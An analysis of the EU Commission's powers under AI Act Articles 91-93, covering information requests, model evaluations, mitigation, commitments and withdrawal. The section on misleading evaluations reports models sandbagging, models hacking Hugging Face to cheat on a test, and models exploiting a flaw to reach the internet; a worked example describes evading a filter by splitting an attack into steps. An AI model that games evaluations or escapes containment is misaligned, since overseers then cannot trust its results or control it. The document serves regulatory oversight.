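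More than a year passed between the request by decision and the opening of that investigation, even though the Commission had evidence from its own searches. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act give the Commission no power to raid a model provider. To find a gap in an answer, the AI Office has to compare it with other material, such as the reports that Code signatories submit, complaints from downstream companies or messages from whistleblowers. The August round may help, because an unusually thin answer stands out when many companies answer similar questions.

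Even that comparison may not reveal a misleading answer. A provider might accurately describe its system for monitoring AI agents but leave out that the system does not cover agents in training. To notice the gap, an official would need to know about it already or ask exactly the right question. Once the Commission finds the omission, it does not have to prove that the provider intended to mislead, because negligence is enough for a fine.

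If the information a provider supplies in response to a request is insufficient to assess compliance, the AI Office can consult the AI Board and then examine the model itself. This can happen even if the provider answered in good faith but had not run the tests that would show whether the model complies.

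## Evaluating the model

An information request gives the AI Office the provider's own account of a model. An evaluation lets the office test the model, or have outside experts test it, and compare the results with that account. Britain and Japan also test models, but *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that the UK institute only publishes its findings and that Japan's Chief AI Officer only reports to a ministry. Neither can require a provider to make changes, but the European Commission can, based on an evaluation's findings.

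### Two grounds for an evaluation

In the consolidated text on the European Commission's site, Article 92(1) gives the AI Office two grounds for evaluating a model. Under the first, the office may evaluate any general-purpose AI model to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. For example, if a developer's documentation contained surprisingly good test results, the office could ask for the underlying data and, if doubts remained, rerun the tests.

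The second ground is to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It covers only systemic-risk models, but the office needs neither an earlier information request nor any sign that the provider has broken a rule. This makes sense because a provider could carry out every required test and still release a dangerous model. The Act mentions "in particular" evaluations that follow a qualified alert about a concrete risk, so an alert is expected but not required. If the Commission is worried about a strong model that does not count as a systemic-risk model, it has to either designate it as one first or rely on the compliance ground.

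The AI Office may evaluate a model on either ground but does not have to, however worrying the evidence. Before an evaluation, it must consult the AI Board. The Board does not have to agree, and Article 92 sets no deadline for its opinion. If the office skipped the consultation to save time, the provider would have a procedural argument in court.

### What an access decision must specify

The Commission can request access to the model for an evaluation. As with an information request, it must state the legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, and must also give its reasons.

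The European Commission's implementing regulation of July 2026 adds practical detail. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, it entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the Commission's powers took effect. The Commission's decision must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions of access. It may also set minimum requirements for performance, latency (how long the model takes to respond) and throughput (how much it can process in a given time). Some tests need thousands of attempts, and a provider could spoil them just by slowing the connection. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation.

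The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". The regulation lists several kinds of access but leaves the list open-ended. It does not rank them or require the Commission to try the least intrusive first.

| Access to | What an evaluator could learn | What the provider risks |
|---|---|---|
| The model through a programming interface (API) | How the model answers prompts, usually with safeguards in place | Little more than with an ordinary customer |
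| Internal versions and tools | How the model behaves in forms that customers cannot use | Leaks about unreleased products, misuse of less protected versions |
| Source code | Whether filters and monitoring software work as the provider describes | Loss of trade secrets, exposure of security flaws |
| Model weights | How the model behaves after retraining, and what happens inside it | Theft of the model itself |
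| The system state during use | Which internal processes lead to an answer, and what happens if the evaluator changes them | Disruption, if the evaluator works on a live service |
| Hosting infrastructure | Whether the provider protects the model as it says | Exposure of its defences |
| Everything employees can access | Potentially all of the above, plus internal test records | All of these risks, and more accounts to protect |

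An evaluator who has only API access cannot easily tell whether a model lacks an ability or is not showing it. If a model does not produce working malware, it may be unable to, it may have been trained to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. This matters because someone who steals the weights can retrain the model and leave out the filter.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) asked for access to two versions of a model, one with safety mitigations and one without. Testing the model without mitigations shows the upper limit of its abilities, and testing it with them shows the risk that remains in practice. The final regulation does not expressly mention a version without mitigations, but if some of the provider's employees work with one, the Commission can demand the same access.

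Access to the weights allows the most thorough tests. Evaluators can retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts don't reveal, and if they hold a copy, they can do so on their own machines, where the provider cannot watch. It is also the most dangerous kind of access to grant, because anyone who copies the weights can keep using the model and remove its safeguards. The danger is much smaller if the weights are already public, and the Commission would then mainly need a decision to see what the provider had held back, such as training code or unreleased versions.

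### What companies and civil society said

The Commission invited comments on a draft of the regulation from 12 March to 9 April 2026, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026).

Industry groups thought the access powers went too far. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, called the access "unlimited and thereby clearly disproportionate". It wanted the API to be the preferred method and access to the model itself a last resort. BSA (2026), a software industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, saw no added value in access to source code and asked the Commission to delete the references to third-party access to weights and to employee-level access. It also wanted evaluators to be able to inspect the system state but not modify it, since Article 92 grants a power to evaluate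 a model, not to intervene in it.

BSA argues against sharing weights mainly on security grounds. It cites a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND listing 38 ways to attack model weights, and warns that governments with weaker security or rule of law could make similar demands. It also notes that the Code of Practice lets providers offer evaluators an API, on-site testing or secure hardware instead.

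Uuk, writing for the Future of Life Institute, supported the access powers. He argued that API tests alone cannot identify some systemic risks, and that naming weights and infrastructure in the regulation would make long legal battles over what the Commission may demand less likely.

BSA's security argument is strong, but it supports restricting where evaluators use the weights more than it supports denying them access. Evaluators could retrain a model or study its internal workings on secure hardware that the provider controls, without taking a copy away. Testing a separate copy would also address the worry about modifying a live model.

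The final regulation kept all the contested kinds of access. BSA had complained that nothing in the draft tied employee-level access to the purpose of an evaluation. The requirement that access be "appropriate" to the evaluation's objectives partly addresses this complaint. BSA had also asked the Commission to make a structured dialogue compulsory before any access decision, but the dialogue remains optional.

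BSA also raised a problem with hosting that the final regulation does not solve. Many providers run their models on other companies' cloud platforms, and an open model may run in thousands of places at once. A provider may have no right to let officials into a data centre it does not own, and Article 92 addresses only the provider and its representative.

The draft also let the Commission order a provider to "disable and remove" logs that could track the Commission's access. Uuk welcomed this, because a provider that can watch the tests could adapt the model's behaviour to them. CCIA Europe objected that switching off logs could conflict with providers' legal duty to keep systemic-risk models secure, and with rules on data protection or finance. BSA added that without logs, a provider cannot verify that evaluators used their access only for the stated purpose.

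The final regulation keeps the power but limits it to what is necessary for the "integrity and confidentiality" of the evaluation. The power seems reasonable for API tests, where a log would mainly reveal the evaluators' questions. It is harder to justify for access to weights, because the log might be the only record of who copied them. BSA suggested a jointly agreed logging protocol. A log that the provider could read only after the evaluation would address much of both sides' concern, and the regulation does not seem to rule one out.

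### How demanding the tests should be

EU law requires the Commission to act proportionately. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) tried to work out what this means for tests of AI models. Several of them work at the AI Office, though they wrote in a personal capacity. They focused mainly on the tests the Act requires of providers, but the same principle binds the Commission when it does the testing.

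On their account, a test must first be suitable. It should be realistic, specific to the risk, scientifically rigorous and able to detect meaningful changes in performance. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less burdensome test would be equally informative. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh what it reveals. They count access to sensitive parts of a model as a burden, which suggests that the Commission should not demand a model's weights if API access would answer the question equally well.

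Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap, unintrusive tests and continuing only if the results are unclear or worrying. They illustrate this with three existing tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software:

- HonestCyberEval directs the model to pieces of code with planted flaws. Failure is informative because the model had so much help, while success is only weak evidence of danger.
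- BountyBench comes closer to the conditions in which security experts work, but takes more effort to set up.
- CyberGym covers a larger and more varied set of flaws and gives statistically stronger results. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

A regulator might require only the first unless other evidence pointed to a higher risk. But Mougan and colleagues concede that nobody has a settled method for comparing how much such tests reveal or weighing that against their burden. If a provider called a test excessive, the Commission would have little established science to cite, though it would have some legal leeway because regulators have discretion in complex technical assessments.

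### Outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and the regulation gives it three ways to find them. It can publish a call for expressions of interest and use the replies to build a standing list, from which it can later choose experts without running a new selection. It can contract an evaluation out through a public procurement procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, which is probably the quickest option. The panel's members have experience in areas such as frontier AI and technical auditing, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026).

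CCIA Europe opposed the direct appointment of panel members, partly because the panel's job includes warning the AI Office about systemic risks. The objection is strongest when an expert would test a model they had helped warn the Office about. With 60 members on the panel, the Commission should usually be able to pick someone else.

When it assesses an expert's independence, the Commission must take into account:

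- any ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources that the expert shares with a provider;
- contracts with the provider concerned, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months;
- earlier evaluations that the expert carried out for the Commission.

None of these automatically disqualifies an expert. Uuk contrasted the draft with the European Medicines Agency's rules, which restrict experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years. He accepted that AI currently has too few qualified evaluators for such strict rules, and proposed lenient limits until August 2028 and tighter ones afterwards. He also wanted experts to declare their interests and to wait 12 months after an appointment before joining a provider.

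The final regulation requires the declaration but not the waiting period. An expert could therefore evaluate a company's model and take a job there soon afterwards. Uuk warned that the prospect of such a job could make experts too favourable to the company.

CCIA Europe wanted providers to be able to object formally to an expert. Providers may now submit reasoned observations if they think an expert does not meet the legal criteria, and the Commission may end the appointment if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove this. That standard is hard to meet, but a lower one would make it easy for providers to delay an evaluation by challenging every expert. The Commission may also remove an expert if a change in circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if they fail to keep confidential information secure.

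### The AI Office's capacity

The Commission may need those experts soon, because its own evaluation unit had only 36 staff in late July 2026. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the Commission was recruiting more people for the AI Office as its responsibilities grew. A Pour Demain report cited by Lawfare found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose AI models by 2030. That figure includes staff for work other than evaluations.

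Senior posts also stayed empty for a long time. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*, reported that the AI safety unit had no head from the office's creation in June 2024 until December 2025. At that point, the office still lacked a lead scientific adviser. According to Euronews (2025), the job advertisement said the adviser would focus particularly on testing and evaluating general-purpose AI models. The University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office* announced that one of its professors had taken the post as the EU began enforcing key parts of the Act. The adviser therefore had little time in the post before the office might have to evaluate a model.

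Computing power may be another limit. When the Commission tests a model through an API, the provider's computers do most of the computation, and the access decision can set how fast they must do it. If the Commission takes a copy of the weights, it needs its own hardware, powerful enough to run the model and secure enough to store it.

The AI Office is developing a system for scoring the outside evaluators who test systemic-risk models under Article 55 and the Code. Nineteen organisations discussed its proposal at a workshop in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The proposed requirements cover expertise and freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. If the office can trust these evaluators' reports, it could run fewer tests itself and reserve them for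 doubtful cases.

The Commission does not appear to have announced any Article 92 evaluation by the end of November 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* mentions "first enforcement actions" but names only the information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On 23 November, the panel was still defining its initial work on evaluations. An evaluation could be under way unannounced, since neither Article 92 nor the regulation's chapter on evaluations requires the Commission to announce one or publish the results, although Uuk had asked for published summaries.

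### How an evaluation can mislead

Even a careful evaluation can produce a false result if the evaluators have too little access or information. In April 2025, the independent evaluator METR tested OpenAI's o3 model and wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model". Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability. METR also lacked information about o3 that it needed to interpret the results. Uuk cites this case and January 2026 research by Charnock and colleagues, which found that outside evaluators typically have only API access and cannot examine a model's internal workings.

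An Article 92 decision can require more access than METR was given voluntarily, but the Commission cannot easily demand an internal version of a model if it does not know that the version exists. A structured dialogue or an information request could help it find out.

Sandbagging is a particular problem for the step-by-step approach that Mougan and colleagues recommend. Their method treats clear failure on an easy test as a reason to stop, because a model that fails it is unlikely to manage the real task. But a model that detects the test and deliberately underperforms would pass as harmless at the easy stage, and nobody would run the harder tests that might have exposed it. The AI Office could guard against this by giving some models a demanding test regardless of their early results, or by retraining a copy to perform as well as it can, though neither method is certain to work.

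A model can also inflate its score by cheating. Stan reported that OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Evaluators therefore need records of how a model reached its answers as well as the answers.

Results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Mougan and colleagues used the discovery of unknown software flaws as their worked example. By July, the OpenAI models had exploited such a flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. A reassuring result on that risk from the start of the year would have been little guide to the models OpenAI was testing in the summer. Tests also become less useful once most models score near the maximum, because the results no longer show which models are more dangerous.

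Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation specifies whether an access decision still applies after a provider updates the model. The Commission could cover later versions in the conditions of its decision. Otherwise, it might finish a report on a model that the provider has already replaced. Rushing the evaluation to avoid this would introduce other errors. Uuk reports that outside evaluators widely believe longer access allows more thorough work, and he asked for the regulation to provide longer evaluations for systemic-risk models. The regulation sets no minimum or maximum duration.

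Even with more access, the AI Office may not learn why a provider considers its model safe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that safety testing depends on decisions about what "safe" means, which result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Providers do not have to disclose these as decisions, and Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make them visible without dictating them. The AI Office can run its own tests instead of relying on a provider's choices, but it must then make and defend the same choices itself.

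Evaluators who spent months inside a company could follow a model through several updates and see how staff make decisions. The AI Office plans an online workshop on these "embedded evaluations" in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Call for participants*. The evaluators would be independent of the provider but have employee-like access to its internal models, systems, staff and documents. The workshop's questions include how long evaluators should stay and when a provider may redact or delay their reports. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading labs.

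Article 92 might already allow the Commission to demand something similar, since the regulation covers everything employees can access and sets no time limit on an evaluation. But the access has to suit the objectives of a particular evaluation, so the Commission would struggle to justify a permanent presence without a specific question to investigate.

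## Commitments and required mitigation

Once the AI Office has found a problem with a model, Article 93 gives the Commission three ways to make the provider fix it while the model stays on sale.

| | Compliance measure, 93(1)(a) | Required mitigation, 93(1)(b) | Binding commitment, 93(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models | All general-purpose models | Any model that an evaluation links to a systemic risk | Systemic-risk models only |
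| What must come first | Nothing specific | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | A structured dialogue in which the provider makes an offer |
| What the provider must do | Meet its duties under Articles 53 and 54 | Reduce the systemic risk | Carry out the mitigation it offered |
| Who proposes the content | The Commission | The Commission | The provider |

The Commission does not appear to have used any of these powers by late November 2026, when Uuk still described it as questioning OpenAI and Anthropic. For now, the main evidence on how they will work is the Act's wording.

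### Compliance measures and the missing Article 55

In the European Commission's current text, point (a) allows the Commission to request that a provider "take appropriate measures to comply" with Articles 53 and 54. It could tell a company to publish its missing training summary, give customers better documentation or appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission does not have to evaluate the model first. Developers that still have no training summary after the copyright questions of August 2026 would be obvious candidates for such a request.

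Compliance with some of these requests is easy to check, such as whether a provider has published a summary online. Checking whether it follows a copyright policy takes more work. An official might put an opt-out notice on a test website and see whether the provider's web crawler copies the pages anyway.

Point (a) does not mention Article 55, which sets extra duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore apparently cannot use point (a) to make a provider of one of these models carry out the adversarial testing that Article 55 requires. It can use point (b) only after an evaluation.

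The omission goes back at least to a February 2024 draft, reproduced on the *Article 68k* page of an online guide to the Act, which referred to a chapter headed "Obligations for provider of general purpose AI models". In the final Act, Articles 53 and 54 are in the section on those general obligations, while Article 55 is in a separate section on systemic-risk models, as the same guide's *Article 55* page shows. The lawmakers probably replaced the chapter reference with article numbers and kept its limits, but that does not show whether they wanted those limits.

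The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets a different text, but it lists the usual methods of EU legal interpretation. Lawyers consider the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding provisions, the purpose, and general principles such as *effet utile*, under which a rule should be read so that it is effective.

The wording and the surrounding provisions both favour a narrow reading of point (a), which excludes Article 55. Article 91 refers to Articles 53 and 55, so the lawmakers could have named Article 55 in point (a) too. More importantly, Article 55 requires providers to mitigate systemic risks. If point (a) covered it, the Commission could require that mitigation without an evaluation, and the threshold in point (b) would serve little purpose.

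The Act's purpose somewhat supports a broader reading. Recital 164, on the Future of Life Institute's site, calls for "the obligations" to be enforceable through requests for measures, with no exception for the systemic-risk duties. But it also mentions mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks", which fits point (b) just as well.

Legal commentators have paid little attention to the problem. Lawfare's analysis and the Future of Life Institute's overview both describe the power as covering a provider's obligations in general, and neither discusses the omission. The narrow reading seems stronger, partly because a court is unlikely to uphold a fine for ignoring a measure that the Commission had no clear power to request.

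Even on that reading, the Commission has several ways to respond to a breach of Article 55 without an evaluation:

- It can fine the provider for infringing the Act's "relevant provisions". This gives the provider a reason to fix the problem but does not prescribe how.
- It can accept a binding commitment, because Article 93(3) does not mention an evaluation. The commitment must address a systemic risk.
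- It can use point (a) to demand proper records of testing, which Article 53 requires. It cannot use it to demand better tests.
- It can turn to restriction under point (c), which has no evaluation condition of its own.

The text thus puts fewer express conditions on restricting a model than on requiring a better filter, which is hard to justify as policy. In many cases the gap will delay the Commission more than it limits its power, since the AI Office can evaluate a systemic-risk model without first showing a breach. The gap matters more for duties that have little to do with how the model behaves. If a provider repeatedly reports incidents late, testing its model will not help, and the Commission may have only informal pressure and fines.

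### What counts as a serious and substantiated concern

The Act does not define the threshold in point (b). The concern must come from the evaluation, so a serious accident can prompt an evaluation but cannot replace one. The phrase "substantiated concern" suggests a need for evidence and reasoning that someone else could check, but not proof that harm will occur. The standard therefore seems higher than the "reason to suspect" that the scientific panel needs for a qualified alert.

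Under point (b), a provider may have to reduce a risk even if it has not breached the Act. This can happen when the provider has run every required test but the tests did not detect the risk.

The risk must also be systemic. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) argues that even one of the most advanced models might not pose systemic risk if, for example, it had near-perfect guardrails. The argument is about classifying models under Article 51, but it would also help a provider contest a request under point (b). A high score on a test of hacking ability shows that a model can hack, but it is little evidence of whether ordinary users can get it to do so.

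To meet the threshold, the Commission would probably want evidence on four points:

- whether the model can carry out the harmful task repeatedly and under realistic conditions;
- whether people can get past the safeguards with the time and skill that real attackers have;
- how much the model adds to what those attackers could already do with other tools;
- how far the harm could spread in the EU, given the model's users and the products built on it.

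A weak result on one point need not be decisive. If a model could help someone start an epidemic, even a small chance that they could get past its safeguards might be enough for the Commission to act. For a risk of widespread but minor fraud, it would need better evidence that the fraud was likely.

Because point (b) depends on an evaluation, a provider also has a reason to delay access. Without test results, the Commission cannot use point (b), even if the delay looks suspicious. It can fine the provider for refusing access, but it would still lack the evidence.

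### Why the Act says "request", and what makes a request binding

*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on the power to halt AI agents, compares Article 93 with the rules for national authorities. If the operator of a risky AI system does not correct it in time, a national authority must itself take measures to prohibit, restrict, withdraw or recall the system. Under Article 93, the Commission requests the provider to act.

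The Act does not explain why it uses the word "request". One reason may be that only the provider can retrain its model or change its filters, but that does not explain why the Act also uses the word for withdrawal. Point (b) of the February 2024 draft used "require" in a sentence that already began with "may request", so removing "require" may have been only a grammatical correction.

Under Article 91, a provider "shall supply" the information requested. Article 93 has no matching sentence about measures. The Future of Life Institute links the duty to comply to the provider's general duty to cooperate with the Commission under Article 53(3).

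Article 101 is a firmer basis. The European Commission's page lists intentionally or negligently failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93" among the grounds for a fine. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under Recital 169, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, ignoring a requested measure is also an infringement that fines should cover. Law firms read the Article 93 power the same way, and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describes it as "requiring corrective or risk-mitigation measures".

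A request under Article 93 is in effect an order, but the Commission depends on the provider to carry it out. The Commission cannot switch on a filter in a company's data centre, and a rich company might decide that keeping a profitable feature is worth the risk of a fine. If the request only asks for "stronger safeguards", a provider that makes a small improvement can also plausibly argue that it complied.

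### Which mitigations the Commission could require

The Code's Safety and Security chapter gives examples of mitigations the Commission can draw on, including filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse harmful requests, and opening access in stages. The security measures include isolating models from other systems and controlling access to their weights.

| Mitigation | What the provider might do | How the AI Office could check |
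|---|---|---|
| Stricter access | Offer advanced hacking functions only to vetted security firms | Inspect the vetting records and apply with a false identity |
| Added safeguards | Block harmful requests with a separate filter | Attack the filter with prompts the provider has not seen |
| Better containment | Run AI agents on isolated machines without internet access | Try to reach an outside server from inside |
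| Protection of weights | Cap the data that can leave the systems holding them | Try to send out a large dummy file |
| Staged release | Widen access only after the model passes agreed tests | Compare test dates and user numbers with the agreed stages |
| Emergency shutdown | Keep a control that stops all running agents | Order a drill and time it |

Anthropic used two of these measures in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It added filters against requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the model's weights. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would need a long time to copy them at that speed, which gives security staff a chance to notice.

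Filters and staged access do little to reduce the risk from a model whose weights are already public, because the provider cannot recall the copies. Mitigation of an open model therefore mostly has to happen before release, although the Commission could still ask for changes to the provider's own hosted service or to the next version.

The models that most need containment may be internal ones. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagreed over whether the Act covered the incidents in which agents had hacked other companies. If the Act applies to a model only once it is on the market, the Commission may be unable to demand better containment during training, when an agent may have few safeguards.

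The Commission could also ask for organisational changes. Its report on the Code covers a commitment to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The people responsible must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Officials could check this by asking who has the authority to delay a release, whether they have ever done so and what budget they have. A filter needs regular updates as attackers find ways around it, so a provider with nobody responsible for updating it may pass an initial test and fail a few months later.

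Any check also needs a standard. Martino Lena is concerned about reliance on providers' own criteria. A request or commitment could reduce that reliance by specifying the test, the pass mark and who runs the test.

Repeated checks take staff away from new cases. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI said that the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (quoted in Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). This seems sensible for mitigation, where one serious case could occupy several specialists for months.

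### Negotiating a commitment or requesting a measure

A commitment can be faster than required mitigation because the Commission does not need to complete an evaluation before accepting one. If a provider admits that its filter is weak, it and the Commission can start on the remedy at once. But unless the AI Office sets a deadline for the dialogue, the provider could keep selling the model while making a series of slightly better offers.

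Once an evaluation is complete, a request under Article 93 may be the quicker option. The Commission can set the deadline itself, and the article does not require it to consult the AI Board. The Commission normally still has to give the provider time to comment.

Either a provider's commitment or a Commission request could be the more precise. The provider knows its own systems and can describe a change exactly, but it can also write convenient exceptions into its commitment. Lawfare warns that "vague assurances without binding force" would show providers that the office was reluctant to confront them. With a request, the Commission controls the wording, but it may know too little about the system to prescribe a technical solution. It would often do better to specify the result and let the provider choose the method, which would also be easier to defend as proportionate.

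A provider is less likely to go to court over a commitment it offered than over a request from the Commission. It could challenge a request by arguing that the evaluation was flawed, the concern was not serious enough or a milder measure would have worked. The Commission might also have political reasons to prefer announcing an agreement with an American company to announcing an order against one. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies, Soares reports.

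In return for a commitment, the Commission can declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Lawfare compares this to competition law, where a company can settle an investigation without a finding that it broke the rules. Without such a finding, other AI companies learn less about what the law requires. They may learn nothing, because Article 93 does not oblige the Commission to publish the commitment.

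It is unclear whether the Commission can directly fine a provider for breaking a binding commitment. Article 101 does not list this as a separate ground, whereas the EU's competition regulation does. The Commission's implementing regulation refers to "measures requested pursuant to Article 93(3)", although that paragraph covers only commitments. The Commission may therefore regard a commitment as a requested measure, which would make a breach punishable. However, an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act, and a provider could fairly object that it had offered the commitment and the Commission had never requested it. The Commission could avoid this dispute by requesting the same mitigation under point (b), provided it had an evaluation to support the request.

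### A worked example

Suppose a provider sells online access to a systemic-risk model that can operate software by itself. The provider has reported that its filter stops 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, but it tested the filter only on single requests. After a qualified alert, the AI Office evaluates the model. Without the filter, the model takes over a simulated company network in 14 of 20 attempts. With the filter on, the evaluators divide the attack into small steps that look like routine maintenance, and they succeed in 9 of 20 attempts.

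The provider objects that the simulated network had no defences. The evaluators add standard monitoring software and still succeed in 5 of 20 attempts. The Commission has evidence that the model is capable, that the filter is weak and that the attack works under fairly realistic conditions. Anyone with a payment card can buy access, and thousands of European companies run networks of the same kind. The Commission concludes that the concern is serious and substantiated.

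The AI Office opens a structured dialogue and allows two weeks for it. The provider first offers to "strengthen safeguards against misuse", which the office rejects as too vague. They agree on these terms:

- within a week, only vetted security firms may use the model on outside networks;
- within six weeks, a new filter will examine whole sessions, and fewer than 1% of divided attacks will get past it;
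- the provider will report monthly on attempted misuse and give the office a test account;
- the same terms will apply to later versions with equal or greater hacking ability.

The Commission makes the commitments binding. If the provider had refused, the Commission could have requested the first two changes under point (b), with the same deadlines and the threat of a fine.

After a week, an official opens an ordinary account and confirms that the model refuses to work on an outside network. The filter takes longer to check. If a fraction *p* of attacks would succeed, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. After 20 failed attempts, the true success rate could still be almost 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. To show that it is below 1%, the evaluators need 299 attempts without a success.

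The evaluators therefore run 300 attacks that the provider has not seen. If none succeeds, the filter passes. If nine succeed, it clearly fails, because a filter that met the 1% limit would let nine or more through less than once in 200 such tests. Three successes would be inconclusive, so the commitment should specify in advance what happens then, such as a larger test. The evaluators also send ordinary maintenance requests, because a filter could pass the attack test by blocking nearly everything.

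Passing the test shows only that the filter blocks attacks similar to those tested. If the monthly reports later show that users are bypassing the filter with a new technique, the office can use its test account to reproduce the bypass and ask the provider to update the filter.

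## Restriction, withdrawal and recall

If mitigation fails, or a danger is too urgent to wait for it, the Commission can request under Article 93(1)(c) that a provider restrict the supply of its model on the EU market, withdraw the model or recall it. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman mentioned these powers as an option for "extreme cases" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

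By late November 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had used its powers to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. In October, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The best evidence on how a withdrawal would work therefore comes from the wording of the law and from shutdowns that other authorities have caused, two in Italy and one in the United States.

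### What the three measures mean for a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 3* page, withdrawal means preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall means getting a system back from its deployers, taking it out of service or disabling its use. The Digital Omnibus did not extend either definition to models, according to the amended text on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* page. This matters because a model on its own is not an AI system under Recital 97 (reproduced by the Future of Life Institute).

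The Act does not define "restriction", but it defines "making available on the market", which for a model means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether for payment or free of charge. A restriction is therefore a limit on that supply.

A court would probably apply the definitions of withdrawal and recall for AI systems to models by analogy, since the terms would otherwise have no settled meaning in Article 93.

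| Measure | Probable meaning for a model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | The provider keeps supplying the model, within limits | Only vetted security firms can use its hacking functions |
| Withdrawal | The provider stops supplying the model in the EU | It closes the service to EU customers and removes the download |
| Recall | The provider also disables what customers already have | It cancels access keys and deactivates copies on customers' devices |

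The analogy is imperfect because the definition of recall covers only systems made available to deployers, and someone who uses AI for private purposes is not a deployer. Read strictly, the definition would exclude a copy on a hobbyist's laptop.

Product law also assumes that a manufacturer hands over goods once, whereas a company that runs a model on its own servers supplies it continuously. Withdrawing such a model might therefore mean cutting off every EU customer at once, or it might mean only stopping new contracts, with existing customers keeping their access until a recall. The Commission could avoid a dispute over which meaning applies by specifying what the provider must switch off, for whom and by when.

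### Almost no conditions in the text

In the European Commission's current text, restriction, withdrawal and recall only have to be "necessary and appropriate". Unlike required mitigation, they do not depend on an evaluation. The Commission does not have to find a systemic risk or a breach of the Act, and the measures are not limited to systemic-risk models. On the wording alone, the Commission could request the withdrawal of a small model because its provider had not published a training summary.

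A court would be unlikely to uphold such a request, because the Commission must act proportionately. The Commission would first have to request the summary and probably fine the provider for refusing.

The text does not require an evaluation, but the Commission would often need one to rule out milder measures. If it withdrew a model because it helped with cyberattacks, the provider would argue that a better filter would have been enough. The Commission would struggle to rebut this without test results, either its own or someone else's. It would need less evidence if the provider had already promised a filter and failed to deliver it.

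The Commission could act without complete proof, because EU law allows precautionary measures when the science is uncertain and the possible harm is serious. In 2002, an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists still disagreed about how much it contributed to resistance in humans. But the court required a scientific risk assessment and ruled out bans based on a purely hypothetical risk. An evaluation in which a model repeatedly gave usable help with a biological weapon would probably meet that standard, but a general worry that the next model might be dangerous would not.

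Proportionality also affects the scope of a measure. Suppose a model's agent functions let ordinary customers break into company networks, while its chat functions cause no particular concern. The Commission would have a much stronger case for switching off the agent functions than for withdrawing the whole model. Cornelißen expects that a restriction could make certain functions or model versions unavailable in the EU.

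Article 93 has no rule on how long a measure lasts or how it ends. A well-drafted request would include a test the provider must pass to get the model back on sale. Without this test, the provider would not know what to fix, and an emergency measure could become permanent by default.

### Interim measures

The Commission gave itself a second route in the implementing regulation on evaluations and fines. Under Article 5(3) of the European Commission's regulation, it can order interim measures against a provider if:

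- the matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act covers;
- it finds at first sight that the provider has infringed the Act;
- it has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.

The order can prevent a model from being made available on the market. The regulation does not require an evaluation, a structured dialogue or consultation with the AI Board before such an order.

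This route is narrower than Article 93 in one respect, because it requires an apparent infringement. A provider might run every required test and build good safeguards, and researchers might then publish a simple trick that defeats them. The danger would be urgent, but the provider may not have broken any rule. The Commission would then have to use Article 93(1)(c).

The restriction on timing is harder to justify. The Commission can no longer order interim measures once it opens fine proceedings, which gives it a reason to delay opening them. Uuk, commenting on the draft, called the restriction arbitrary because investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious risk can emerge halfway through, but the final text kept it. The Commission can still request measures under Article 93 after fine proceedings open.

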